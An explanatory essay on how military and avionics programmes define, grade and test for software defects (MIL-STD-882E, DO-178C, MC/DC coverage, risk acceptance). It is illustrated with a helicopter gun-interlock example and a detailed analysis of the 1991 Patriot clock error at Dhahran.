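# Zero-defect release practice in safety-critical military and embedded software, and what it offers for AI-written code

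## What a defect-free release means

Embedded software is software built into a machine to run it, such as the programs in a car's brakes, an aircraft's flight controls or a missile's guidance unit. *Mission-Critical Systems* (1992), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, calls computer hardware or software embedded if it is physically part of a weapon and necessary for its full mission. If a flight control program does the wrong thing, the crew may die before anyone can correct it. Since the 1960s the organisations that build such systems have developed methods for releasing software with few defects or, as some of them claim, with none. Programmers now give AI systems a growing share of their work, and these methods are the obvious candidates for checking the resulting code.

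### From the radar to the missile

Fire control is the work of directing a weapon onto a target. In air defence, a radar first sends out pulses and receives echoes from an object. The computer joins successive echoes into a track, which is an estimate of where the object is, how fast it is moving and where it will be a moment later. It compares the track with other information, such as height, speed and any reply to an electronic challenge, to work out whether the object is an airliner, a friendly aircraft or an incoming missile. An officer at a console usually decides whether to fire, but in some operating modes the program gives the order under rules the crew set beforehand. After launch, the computer predicts where the missile and target will meet and steers the missile there. Finally, the system checks whether the target is gone, in case the crew needs a second shot.

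The US Coast Guard's *USCG Combat System Certification Policy* (2018) summarises these steps in five verbs: plan, detect, control, engage, assess. Large systems spread the steps over several sites. The Bell System paper *SAFEGUARD Data-Processing System* describes how one radar site in Safeguard, the American missile defence system of the 1970s, watched at long range, picked out threatening objects and tracked them, but guided no missiles. A second site took over the trajectories, added data from its own radar and guided the interceptors. Both sites reported to a command centre. The computer scientist David Parnas wrote that software for the missile shield President Reagan proposed in 1983 would have to, among other things, tell decoys from warheads and judge the effect of each attempt to destroy a target. Each step uses numbers from the step before it, so an early error affects every later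 step. In 1991, a tracking error caused a Patriot battery to fail to stop a Scud missile at Dhahran.

### Defects, failures and specification errors

A *defect* is a flaw in requirements, code, data or configuration that can make a system behave wrongly. For example, a patrol boat might carry a program that sounds an alarm when another vessel comes close. The specification, which states what the program must do, requires the alarm to sound when the range is 500 metres or less. The radar reports range in whole metres. If the programmer writes "less than 500", the code has a defect, because the alarm will not sound when the radar reports exactly 500 metres.

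The team tests the program at 600, 400 and 100 metres, finds nothing wrong, and freezes the code, the specification and the test records together as version 1.0. The frozen set is a *baseline*, and nobody may change any part of it without a recorded decision. The navy approves version 1.0 for use at sea. Both the approval and the approved version are called a *release*. For two years nobody notices anything, because the alarm sounds only a moment late when an approaching vessel passes from 500 metres to 499. Then a vessel anchors at a measured 500 metres and the alarm stays silent, which is a *failure*. The crew files a problem report, and an engineer traces the failure to the comparison in the code. The faulty comparison is an *escaped defect*, a defect found only after release.

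Suppose instead that the programmer had written the comparison correctly. A speedboat approaches at 40 knots and the alarm sounds at 500 metres, giving the crew about 24 seconds before the boat arrives, but they need a minute. The people who chose 500 metres had fishing boats in mind. Their choice is a *specification error*, a defect in the statement of what the program must do, and code that implements the specification correctly will reproduce it.

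Official definitions differ on how much of this counts as a defect. The Department of Defense's *Software Engineering for Continuous Delivery of Warfighting Capability* (2025) defines a defect as, among other things, a condition that fails to meet the product's requirements "or end user expectation", which would include the badly chosen 500 metres. A team that counts only departures from the written requirement could report zero defects for the same program. The guide also counts defects that escape at two handovers, from the developers to the integration testers and from the organisation to its users, so a figure for escaped defects means little unless the reader knows which handover it covers.

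Defects can lie dormant for a long time in real systems too. The National Research Council's *Critical Code* (2010) recounts the first flight of F-22 fighters across the international date line, from Hawaii towards Japan. Navigation, fuel systems and part of the communications stopped working, the crews could not reset them, and the pilots followed their tankers back to Hawaii by sight. A retired general told CNN that the cause was an error in a couple of lines of code, among millions, and that the correction took 48 hours. By his account, the defect had been present on every earlier flight but caused no failure until the aircraft reached the date line.

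Specification errors are harder to count, but unclear requirements are common. Of the fifteen military systems GAO listed in 1992, ten lacked well-defined requirements and eight lacked adequate testing methods. GAO had picked troubled projects from its own earlier reports and warned that this was not a statistical study, so the figures show that the problem recurs but not how common it is across all programmes.

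### How programmes grade their problem reports

No large programme corrects everything that its testers find, and US defence programmes therefore grade each problem report by its consequences. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-498*, a software development standard of the 1990s, made this compulsory in its appendix *Category and Priority Classifications for Problem Reporting*, though a developer could use another scheme if the customer approved. The usual scale has five classes. Their wording varies between documents, but in substance they are:

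| Class | Effect of the problem |
|---|---|
| 1 | Prevents an essential task, or endangers people |
| 2 | Degrades an essential task, and nobody knows a work-around |
| 3 | Degrades an essential task, but a work-around exists |
| 4 | Inconveniences the operator without affecting an essential task |
| 5 | Anything else |

A problem's class determines when the developer must correct it. *Discrepancy Reporting*, an AcqNotes reference page for acquisition staff, uses a similar scale. Under that scale, the developer must correct problems in the first class, and generally those in the second, before anyone uses the software in the actual system. Problems in the third class can wait until the next planned release or until operations need the correction.

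A defect's class can depend on who grades it. The patrol boat's programmer might put the silent alarm in class 4 because it affects only a single metre of range, while the crew that slept through the night beside an unknown vessel might put it in class 1. DOT&E's *Reliability Growth Software Reliability Tracking Example*, a sample plan from the Pentagon's operational test office, describes one remedy. The subcontractor that wrote the code proposes a level, then the lead contractor and the government's programme office each analyse the report independently and change the level where they disagree. Without such a check, a product can appear to have no defects in the top class because people graded them lower. In StickyMinds' *Clarify Your Ranking for System Problem Reports*, a consultant recalls a development manager who proudly announced that his product had no defects at level 0, the ones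 his team had to fix before shipping. The manager could not say how many there were at the next level, and his developers and testers were still arguing over the grades.

### What "zero" leaves in

In practice, "zero defects" usually means no known, open defects in the most severe classes. The Department of Defense set such a condition in a memorandum of 31 May 1994, *Software Maturity Criteria for Dedicated Operational Test and Evaluation of Software-Intensive Systems*, after GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1993) found that the Pentagon lacked consistent guidance on when software was mature. The memorandum governs entry to the operational test, which comes before the decision to deploy a system or produce it at full rate. To enter, a system must have no known Priority I or II problem that amounts to a deficiency on a "critical operational issue", one of the questions the test has to answer.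 Priority III problems may remain if the programme documents them and analyses their effect on the mission. The software must be in a controlled baseline, and the developers must finish their changes before the test begins unless the test agency agrees otherwise.

So a system can satisfy the memorandum and still have any number of lesser defects, serious defects that touch no critical issue, and defects that nobody has found. The memorandum also doesn't set a rule for fielding. OPTEVFOR, the Navy's operational test command, goes further in its instruction on software, whose aims include keeping immature software out of deployment as well as out of the trial. The Department of Defense's 2025 guide applies much the same threshold to acquisition milestones generally. It requires programmes to deal with Severity 1 and 2 defects before they can pass. It also warns that many Severity 3 defects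 in one area can leave a system badly degraded, or so full of work-arounds that it is of little use.

Software can be deployed with known problems, even severe ones, if someone with authority accepts them. The US Coast Guard certifies a ship's combat system through a "bounded statement of risk", which sets out what the system can and cannot do and how those limits could affect safety and the mission. The certifying authority may formally accept known issues with moderate, significant or severe operational impact, and may forbid or limit the use of the affected equipment until engineers correct it. This is more candid than claiming zero defects, because the known problems stay on record along with the decisions made about them.

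All these conditions concern known defects, and there is no direct way to count the ones nobody has found. The Department of Defense's guide describes a way to estimate how many remain by plotting the defects found over time and fitting a curve that rises and then levels off. The method works only after about 60 per cent of the defects have been found, and even then its forecasts are accurate only to within 10 to 20 per cent. A team cannot know that it has passed 60 per cent without some estimate of the total, so the method partly depends on the estimate it is meant to produce.

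Getting closer to zero defects also takes much more testing effort. The National Research Council cites figures by the software cost analyst Capers Jones in which removing 90 per cent of defects corresponds to spending 39 per cent of development effort on testing, removing 96 per cent to spending 48 per cent, and removing 99.9 per cent to spending 58 per cent. A program with 1,000 defects would have 100, 40 and 1 left at those levels. If the rest of the work stays the same size, the testing effort more than doubles between the first level and the last. This helps to explain why safety standards reserve their most demanding checks for software that could do the most harm.

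### Where the phrase comes from

The "Zero Defects" programme began at the Martin Company's plant in Orlando, Florida, which built the Pershing missile for the US Army, according to Lockheed Martin's company history *Zero Defects* (2018). Philip Crosby, the quality control manager on Pershing, laid down four principles: quality means conformance to requirements; preventing defects is better than inspecting for them; the standard is zero defects; and quality is measured by the cost of non-conformance. *Development and Control of the Pershing Quality Program*, an engineering paper on the same effort, dates the missile's operational service from June 1962. The paper's main lesson is that people perform to the level their managers tolerate, and that proper motivation can bring them much closer to zero defects.

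The company history credits Crosby's standards with a 25 per cent fall in the Pershing programme's rejection rate and a 30 per cent fall in scrap costs. It gives no period for either figure and no comparison with another plant, and a workforce building a new missile improves with practice anyway. The reported results were also still some way short of zero defects. The Pentagon nevertheless took up the idea quickly. It published a handbook, *A Guide to Zero Defects*, on 1 November 1965, and set up programmes in its own establishments that relied on motivation, better communication and visible recognition for good work.

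W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician who taught quality control in post-war Japan, thought such campaigns useless or worse. In the tenth of his fourteen points for managers, he tells them to get rid of slogans and targets that ask the workforce for zero defects. He argued that most causes of poor quality lie in the system of work, which only management can change, and that urging workers to overcome faults they can't control breeds resentment. Some defenders of Crosby, whom *Three Experts on Quality Management* credits with popularising the phrase, think the standard binds managers first. Quality Magazine's *Quality Is Easy* argues that the head of the firm must adopt zero defects personally, that defects will still occur, and that each one calls for action to stop it recurring. On that reading, the two sides mainly disagree about whether setting the standard changes anything by itself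 or whether only changes to the process do.

Deming's view seems to fit software better. In a missile factory, a defect is often a single unit that differs from the drawing, such as one with a bad weld that a more careful welder would have avoided. Copies of a program are practically exact, so they all have the same defects, which come from the requirements, the design or the coding. Care still matters in programming, but the patrol boat's programmer could not have discovered through care alone that 500 metres was too short. Crosby's preference for prevention over inspection does carry over from Pershing to software.

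### A claim from Bell Labs

Some engineers say defect-free delivery is an ordinary achievement. In the abstract for an IEEE Systems Council lecture, *Can Systems Engineering help in Zero-Defect-Delivery (ZDD)?*, a former Bell Labs engineer writes that he routinely offered $5 for each bug found in his team's software and "never had to pay out in eight years". He later became deputy chief engineer on GPS-OCX, the ground control system for the GPS satellites, where he asked who would make the same offer to the customer for a delivered requirement. Almost everyone told him it was impossible. He calls the Bell Labs project much more challenging than GPS-OCX.

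The abstract gives no project data. The reward may have gone unclaimed because the software had no defects, because users didn't think $5 was worth the effort of looking for a bug, or because the team defined "bug" narrowly. Before accepting the claim, a reader would want to know which product it was, how large it was, how many sites ran it, and for how many hours under what load. The reader would also want the complete log of problem reports after each release, in all classes, graded by someone outside the team. The abstract names the computer scientist Donald Knuth as another who made such an offer, but Knuth did pay people who found errors in his typesetting program TeX, and he published a log of those errors, so his record is open to inspection in a way that the Bell Labs record is not.

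The abstract also quotes, with approval, a 1997 keynote in which John Vu said that every system failure had come from bad design, never from bad coding. The F-22 case is a counterexample, if the general described it correctly. The wager is also limited because, in the form offered to GPS-OCX colleagues, it covers a requirement as delivered, and a crew with 24 seconds' warning could not have collected on it.

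### Two questions

A claim that software is free of defects can mean either that the code matches the specification or that the specification matches the world in which the system will run. Engineers call checking the first verification and checking the second validation, though usage varies. The US Coast Guard defines verification as evidence that design, development, testing and product conform to the applicable standards, practices and policies, and validation as evidence that the system will satisfy operational requirements and the needs of its users.

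An engineer can work on the first question by comparing the code with the specification, and for some programs can settle it with a machine-checked proof. Answering the second requires facts that may not be in either, such as how fast the other boats are, how long a crew takes to react, or how many hours the system will run before anyone restarts it.

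## How the safety standards set the amount of checking

Safety standards require more checking when a failure could do more harm. American military programmes use MIL-STD-882E for systems of every kind. Makers of civil aircraft and many military aircraft programmes use DO-178C for the software on board.

### Severity and control in MIL-STD-882E

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) has engineers begin with hazards, which are conditions that could lead to an accident. For hardware, they grade a hazard by combining how bad the accident would be with how likely it is, and they can often estimate the likelihood from records of similar parts. Software is generally written for one application and has no such record, so the standard has engineers consider how much control the software has over the dangerous equipment.

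Suppose a helicopter carries a gun in a turret under its nose, and the turret can swing far enough for shells to hit the rotor blades. The pilot and the gunner each have a trigger. A software function called firing permission closes the firing circuit when either trigger is pulled, but must keep the circuit open while the barrel points at the blades. The hazard is that the gun fires at that angle.

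The engineers first grade the severity. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, or cost $10 million or more. It is critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. Marginal and negligible accidents do less harm. A helicopter that shoots off its own rotor blades will probably crash, so this hazard is catastrophic.

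Next they grade the software's control. The crew's fingers on the triggers might seem to leave people in charge, but the crew rely on the software to hold fire at the wrong angle, and nobody can call back a shell. Nothing else in the design can step in, so the function is autonomous with respect to this hazard. The two grades meet in a matrix, which gives the software criticality index:

| Software's control over the hazard | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
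|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: nothing can reliably step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard has time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant: someone or something else must complete the command, and several independent safeguards exist | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: the software only informs decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

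Firing permission gets index 1, the most demanding. The index determines the level of rigour, meaning the set of checks that the programme must carry out:

| Index | What the programme must analyse | What it must test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth, safety-specific tests |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth, safety-specific tests |
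| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth, safety-specific tests |
| 4 | Nothing specified | Safety-specific tests |
| 5 | Nothing | Nothing specific to safety |

A designer can change the index without changing the code. If a mechanical switch also breaks the firing circuit whenever the barrel reaches the forbidden angle, the function moves to the second row, but the index stays at 1 because people could still die. If there are several independent safeguards and a separate control must complete the firing command, the function moves to the third row, the index becomes 2, and the programme no longer has to analyse the code. This gives designers a reason to give software less control, which is often safer anyway because a mechanical switch still works if the software's specification was wrong.

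A person in the loop doesn't always lower the index. The second row also covers software that only displays information, if the operator must act on it immediately to prevent an accident. An air defence console could belong there if it shows an airliner as a missile when the operator has only seconds to decide.

### What counts as in-depth testing

The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) breaks the standard's short task list into dozens of specific tasks. At every index from 4 to 1, developers test the individual units of safety-significant code, and software safety staff review each safety test case. At indices 3 to 1, the tests must execute every statement in the code. At indices 2 and 1, they must also exercise the logic of each decision, and testers must feed in abnormal values, such as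 zeros, out-of-range numbers and corrupted messages. Only index 1 requires a detailed walkthrough of the code and modified condition/decision coverage, a stricter test of the logic that DO-178C also requires.

The guide labels most of these coding and testing tasks best practice, and the customer and developer can agree to change the list. The code is reviewed independently only if the customer orders it. So two programmes with the same index can do quite different amounts of checking.

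A programme can also leave tasks out. If the helicopter's maker skips any index 1 task, the standard requires the programme manager to record the software's contribution to risk as high. The manager must then either pay for the missing work or ask someone with authority to accept the high risk formally. The recorded risk is serious for index 2, medium for index 3 and low for index 4.

The tables above come from the 2012 text, which the Pentagon has since amended. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the version of 27 September 2023 as current. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E*, a set of Pentagon slides, that Change 1 carried out part of a plan to reduce civilian harm and that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. A successor, MIL-STD-882F, would follow only if a joint working group recommended it and the Defense Standardization Council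 approved. In 2025 the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering still listed the update among the working group's tasks.

### The five levels of DO-178C

Aviation authorities in North America and Europe use DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (2011), to approve software. Engineers give each piece of software a level from A to E according to the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet. One objective, for example, is to show that the code complies with its detailed requirements. For some objectives the standard requires independence, which means that someone other than the author must do the checking.

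The examples in the table come from an article in Aerospace Testing International by Andrew Longhurst (2026), who runs Wittenstein high integrity systems, a supplier to the industry. The safety assessment for an actual aircraft could place the same equipment elsewhere in the table. The counts come from the standard's annex.

| Level | Worst effect of failure | Example | Objectives | With independence | Code that tests must exercise |
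|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Flight controls | 71 | 30 | Each condition in each decision |
| B | Hazardous | Brakes | 69 | 18 | Both outcomes of each decision |
| C | Major | Flight management | 62 | 5 | Each statement |
| D | Minor | Maintenance recorder | 26 | 2 | No set amount |
| E | None | In-flight entertainment | 0 | 0 | No set amount |

Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, but level A requires independence for twelve more, so much of the difference between them is in who does the checking. The number of objectives drops most from level C to level D, which omits most of the checks on detailed design and code.

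Traceability links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The helicopter's developers might treat firing permission as level A, with a high-level requirement that the gun must not fire while the barrel points at the rotor blades. A low-level requirement would turn this into numbers, such as holding fire whenever the barrel is more than 12 degrees above the horizontal. The developers would link that requirement to the lines of code that compare the angle with 12, and to the tests that check the comparison. An auditor can follow the links in both directions to find requirements that were never implemented and code that no requirement calls for.

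The testers write their tests from the requirements and only then measure how much of the code the tests ran, which is called structural coverage. If some lines never ran, the testers missed a case, the requirements are incomplete, or the code shouldn't be there. Structural coverage is therefore mainly a check on the tests and the requirements. A team that writes tests just to reach the lines that didn't run will raise the percentage but lose most of the benefit.

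Longhurst writes that verifying level A code often costs more than writing it, and that full coverage at this level is one of the main factors in cost and schedule. He gives no figures and his firm works in this market, but the claim is plausible because so many level A objectives concern verification.

### Four tests out of eight

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, applies to decisions that combine several yes-or-no conditions. In the helicopter's code, the decision to close the firing circuit might read "A and (B or C)", where A means that the barrel is clear of the rotor blades, B that the pilot is pulling the trigger and C that the gunner is pulling the other one. Three conditions can combine in eight ways. MC/DC requires the testers to show that each condition can change the result by itself while the others stay the same, and for this decision four tests are enough:

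| Test | A: barrel clear | B: pilot's trigger | C: gunner's trigger | Gun fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the result changes, so A has an effect of its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 show it for C. A decision with *n* separate conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests under this rule, while trying every combination takes 2 to the power *n*. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests, compared with 1,024 for every combination.

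The four tests can miss a defect. Suppose that the programmer has misread "or" and written code that fires when exactly one of the two triggers is pulled. All four tests still give the correct result, and they also achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. But if the pilot and the gunner pull their triggers together, the gun doesn't fire. The defect appears only when A, B and C are all true, which is one of the four combinations left out. A careful tester working from the requirement might well try both triggers at once, but MC/DC doesn't require it. Four tests out of eight therefore can't support Longhurst's claim that MC/DC gives assurance that "every logical path and gate within the code functions correctly".

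Meeting the rule also does not show that the numbers in the code are right. If the programmer types 21 degrees where the requirement gives 12, the condition "barrel clear" still takes both values in the tests, and MC/DC can reach 100 per cent even though the gun can fire into the rotor. Only a test between 12 and 21 degrees would reveal the mistake. Coverage also cannot reveal a missing condition. If the barrel can also point at a fuel tank and no requirement mentions this, there is no code for that case, so the coverage measurement shows no gap. Tests that achieve full coverage can also miss errors that depend on timing or build up over hours of running.

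### Who signs for a weapon

Once the checks are complete, someone has to decide whether the weapon may go into service with the remaining risk. In the US Navy, the programme office buying a weapon takes its safety evidence to the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, which examines it independently. A 2005 chart by NOSSA, the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, shows members from the fleet, the Naval Safety Center, the Marine Corps, the Navy's air and sea systems commands, and its bomb disposal and health specialists. The board reviews a weapon repeatedly through its life, so members can object while the design is still cheap to change.

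Few members of such a board can judge source code. In the late 1980s the board began to set up technical panels for subjects that need special expertise. Slides from a 2011 NDIA fuze conference list a Software System Safety Technical Review Panel among them. For a weapon that several services share, the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.69* (2014) has the services' boards, including those for software, work together and give one set of findings.

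Accepting the risk is a separate decision from the board's findings. The Navy and Marine Corps Public Health Center's *Weapon System Explosive Safety Review Board (WSESRB)* says that the centre, as a board member, makes recommendations to the officials in charge. NOSSA's chart assigns acceptance of the risks to the programme manager. Under Navy practice, though, the programme manager accepts only medium and low risks. The programme executive officer, who is more senior, accepts serious risks, and the service's acquisition executive accepts high ones.

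MIL-STD-882E also requires a user representative to agree formally before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. For as long as the system exists, the government must keep a record of the exact configuration that the decision covered. So if the helicopter's maker skipped the code analysis, the acquisition executive could still accept the high risk in writing, and the record would show who accepted it and for which version.

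If the software changes later, part of this work must be repeated. Under the guide by the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities, one of the developer's software safety engineers must sign each change request that affects safety. From index 3 upwards, the testers rerun all the tests of any safety function that has changed. They must test ordinary software just as strictly if nothing separates it from the safety functions. Even small changes therefore take a lot of work, but the Department of Defense now wants programmes to deliver software in small increments over many short cycles.

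### What the Army asks of a missile supplier

A supplier generally does the checks that its contract pays for. The *Reliable Software Statement of Work Language Guidance* (2022), from the U.S. Army's Aviation and Missile Center, offers model wording for the part of a weapon or combat system contract that lists the work. Officials choose from its nine tasks according to the type of programme, its stage and its risks.

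The tasks tie the software to a reliability target. If the Army wants 95 of every 100 missiles to complete their flight, the supplier must include software in its model of how the missile can fail, and give the software a share of the five permitted failures. The supplier predicts early in development whether the software will stay within that share, and later checks the prediction against test results. It must also report every software failure to the government through the same system as hardware failures. In a failure modes analysis, its engineers ask how each function might go wrong, such as by acting too late, in the wrong order or not at all, and what would happen as a result. The remaining tasks are a risk assessment, a written plan and a programme of tests.

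Without the plan, a supplier might intend to rely on its experts' opinion for every task, and the government would find out too late. When time is short, the Army gives first priority to testing a weapon's trajectories, values at the limits, faults and zeros. Measuring the trend in failures comes second, because a stable trend doesn't show that anyone tried the inputs most likely to cause a failure.

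This seems to conflict with MIL-STD-882E, which holds that engineers can hardly determine the failure probability of a single software function, but the two approaches deal with different events. If a missile computer restarts once in every fifty hours of testing, engineers can count the restarts. A function that might fire at the rotor blades once in ten million hours fails too rarely to count, so they have to rely on prescribed checks.

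### Whether compliance means fewer defects

The main criticism of these standards is that an audit can show that people completed every required task, but not how many defects they missed. The code with the misread "or", for example, would pass an MC/DC audit. LaRue and Ruiz (2025), in *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, find that the military standard barely defines which analyses and safeguards suit each level of risk, and they propose borrowing both from the car industry's safety standard. Loosely defined tasks make compliance even less informative, because the work it represents then varies from one programme to the next.

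Defenders of the standards can reply that an authority can check whether a supplier did the work, but can't inspect for defects that nobody has found. The Department of Defense claims only that the prescribed tasks increase confidence that software will perform as specified and reduce the number of ways it could contribute to a hazard. It also expects engineers to analyse the hazards, which might lead them to notice the fuel tank that no requirement mentions. Longhurst adds that testing at the end can't give a product quality, so a team has to apply the discipline at every stage.

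This is a reasonable defence of the method, but the evidence about results is thin. Longhurst concedes that nobody can measure how many lives DO-178C has saved, yet calls its effect on safety "incontrovertible". Airliners' safety record is consistent with his view, though engines, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. A fairer test would compare defects found after release in similar programs checked to different levels, but he offers no such comparison. By contrast, the U.S. Army lists among its lessons that weapon software causes too many restarts and that the Pentagon learns of software shortfalls far too late, though it doesn't record which standards those programmes had followed. Analysts also found defects in already certified software on the C-130J transport aircraft.

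Software can also meet its requirements and still be unsafe. The Boeing 737 MAX's certified flight control software pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Investigators faulted the design and Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond. More coverage testing would only have confirmed that the code followed its requirements.

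## The Patriot failure at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 98. Alpha Battery, a Patriot air defence unit, was protecting the nearby air base, but it never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a time calculation in the battery's main computer that became less accurate the longer the computer ran. By then the computer had been running for more than 100 hours.

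The Patriot's designers expected it to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying over Europe at up to about Mach 2. They also expected it to stay in one place for only a few hours, so that the enemy couldn't find it. Upgrades in the 1980s allowed it to engage ballistic missiles. But in Saudi Arabia and Israel, the batteries stayed in more or less permanent positions to defend against Scuds, which fly at about Mach 5.

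### How the range gate works

The radar first searches a wide stretch of sky. When an object has the characteristics of a Scud, the computer uses its speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be at a later pulse. The computer processes only the echoes from the range gate, a limited region around the predicted position. If it finds the object there, it accepts the object as a Scud and keeps tracking it. If the range gate is empty, it treats the detection as a false alarm.

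The gate spares a slow computer from processing the whole sky, but an error in the time puts the gate in the wrong place, and the system then loses a real missile. *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), a student seminar paper, reports that Alpha Battery's operators saw no sign of the Scud, although they were expecting it because another unit had tracked it on its way to Dhahran. The battalion's commander, watching a monitor in an underground bunker, saw the Scud come within about 20 miles of the air base and could tell that Alpha Battery's radar wasn't tracking it, according to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991).

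### A tenth of a second in binary

The computer kept time as a whole number of tenths of a second since it was last started. To convert this count to seconds, the program multiplied it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 never ends (0.000110011001100...), just as one third never ends in decimal. The computer's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, were 24 bits long, so the program used a value cut off after 23 binary places. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* gives this value as 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰). Every converted time was therefore too short by about one part in a million.

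The error in seconds is the running time multiplied by 2⁻²⁰. After eight hours (28,800 seconds) the error is 0.0275 seconds, and after 100 hours it is 0.3433 seconds. GAO's table converts these errors into distances. The last column below shows the distances for the same errors at 3,750 miles per hour, the Scud speed GAO gives elsewhere.

| Hours since start-up | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate, GAO (metres) | Shift at 3,750 mph (metres) |
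|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 276 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 414 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 575 |

A shift of 687 metres in 0.3433 seconds implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, or nearly 4,500 miles per hour. GAO does not explain the difference, but it doesn't change the conclusion. Israeli data showed a 20 per cent shift after 8 hours, and Patriot officials said the system would not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent. Since the shift grows in proportion to running time, it reaches 50 per cent at 20 hours and 250 per cent at 100 hours.

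### Why the error did not cancel

This explanation has a gap. To predict where a missile will be, the program needs the time between two radar pulses, not the time since the computer started. Suppose two pulses arrive one second apart after 100 hours. If the program converts both times with the same short value of 0.1, both come out 0.3433 seconds too early, and the difference between them is wrong by only a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves about 2 millimetres.

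Skeel made this objection in July 1992 and reported the findings of further inquiries. The Patriot's software was about 20 years old and written in assembly language. Programmers modified it several times during the Gulf deployment to cope with fast ballistic missiles. At least one modification added a routine that converted the clock time more accurately. The program needed this conversion in about half a dozen places, but the programmers didn't call the new routine in all of them.

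The program was therefore subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one. In the example, it calculates the time of the earlier pulse as 359,999.6567 seconds and the later one as 360,001.0000, which gives an interval of 1.3433 seconds instead of the true 1 second. It then puts the gate more than half a kilometre too far along the Scud's path. The defect arose because the programmers improved the conversion in only some of the places that needed it. If they had left the old conversion everywhere, the errors would have cancelled.

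Skeel doesn't identify the people he asked or the update that introduced the routine. GAO examined the machine instructions itself, and its report doesn't mention a second conversion routine. Still, Skeel's account is probably the better one because it explains why running time mattered at all, which GAO's does not.

Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, examines an earlier design decision, the use of time since start-up to calculate a missile's distance. Martyn Thomas, a participant in a system safety discussion list, had asked why a program should need that time. Counting from the start of the current radar scan, for example, would have kept the numbers and their errors small. Ladkin concludes that a more suitable measure of time would have prevented the miscalculation even with the poor conversion, as would an accurate conversion of the time since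 start-up. His paper wrongly assumes that the battery fired and missed, but the argument about the clock doesn't depend on that.

### Two weeks in February

The Army's Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, which maintained the software, knew about the shifting gate two weeks before the attack. The dates come from GAO, except those for the tapes' journey, which come from Saǧlam.

| Date in 1991 | Event |
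|---|---|
| 11 February | The office received the Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift after 8 hours |
| 16 February | The office released corrected software |
| 21 February | The office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but gave no number of hours |
| 23–24 February | The tapes left the United States and reached Riyadh |
| 25 February | The Scud hit the barracks |
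| 26 February | The corrected software reached Dhahran |

The data came from Israel because Israeli commanders had attached recorders to their Patriots. The system had no built-in recorder, and US commanders decided not to use portable ones because they thought these might shut it down unexpectedly. Saǧlam adds that a malfunction had appeared right after someone plugged one in. The fear was reasonable under missile attack, but the decision left the Army with little evidence of how its own batteries were performing and no recording from Alpha Battery on the night of the attack. Army investigators called the software error the most likely explanation but said that nobody would ever know the exact reason for certain.

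Project officials thought the Israeli case was unusual and that other crews didn't run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They corrected the software anyway, but they did not use the Israeli figures to work out when tracking would fail. They could have done so with simple proportion, since 20 per cent at 8 hours implies 50 per cent at 20 hours.

Accounts differ on whether the batteries were warned. The Seattle Times, citing Army documents obtained by the Associated Press, reported that technicians regarded the problem as minor and that nobody sent the batteries an alert. GAO, which investigated later and interviewed the project's staff, reported that a warning message was sent on 21 February. In both accounts, the crews did not learn how many hours of operation were too many.

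The crews could have avoided the problem by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Restarting every 8 hours would have kept the shift to about 20 per cent. Over 100 hours, this would have taken 12 restarts and at most 18 minutes, and the six batteries protecting Dhahran could have restarted at different times. By comparison, installing a new version of the software required shutting a battery down for at least one to two hours, and the Army modified the software six times during the conflict.

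### Which checks would have caught it

The code defect was in a change, so a review of that change was the natural place to catch it. A reviewer could have listed every place where the program converted the clock time and checked that each one called the new routine. There were only about half a dozen, but the reviewer would have had to find them in a program that Saǧlam puts at over a million lines. Structural coverage would probably have missed the defect, because tests can execute every line of the conversion code soon after start-up, and after ten minutes the gate has moved by only about a metre. A better test would have set the clock counter to 3,600,000, the value it reaches after 100 hours, and compared the converted times. That test takes seconds, but the tester has to know that the counter can get that high.

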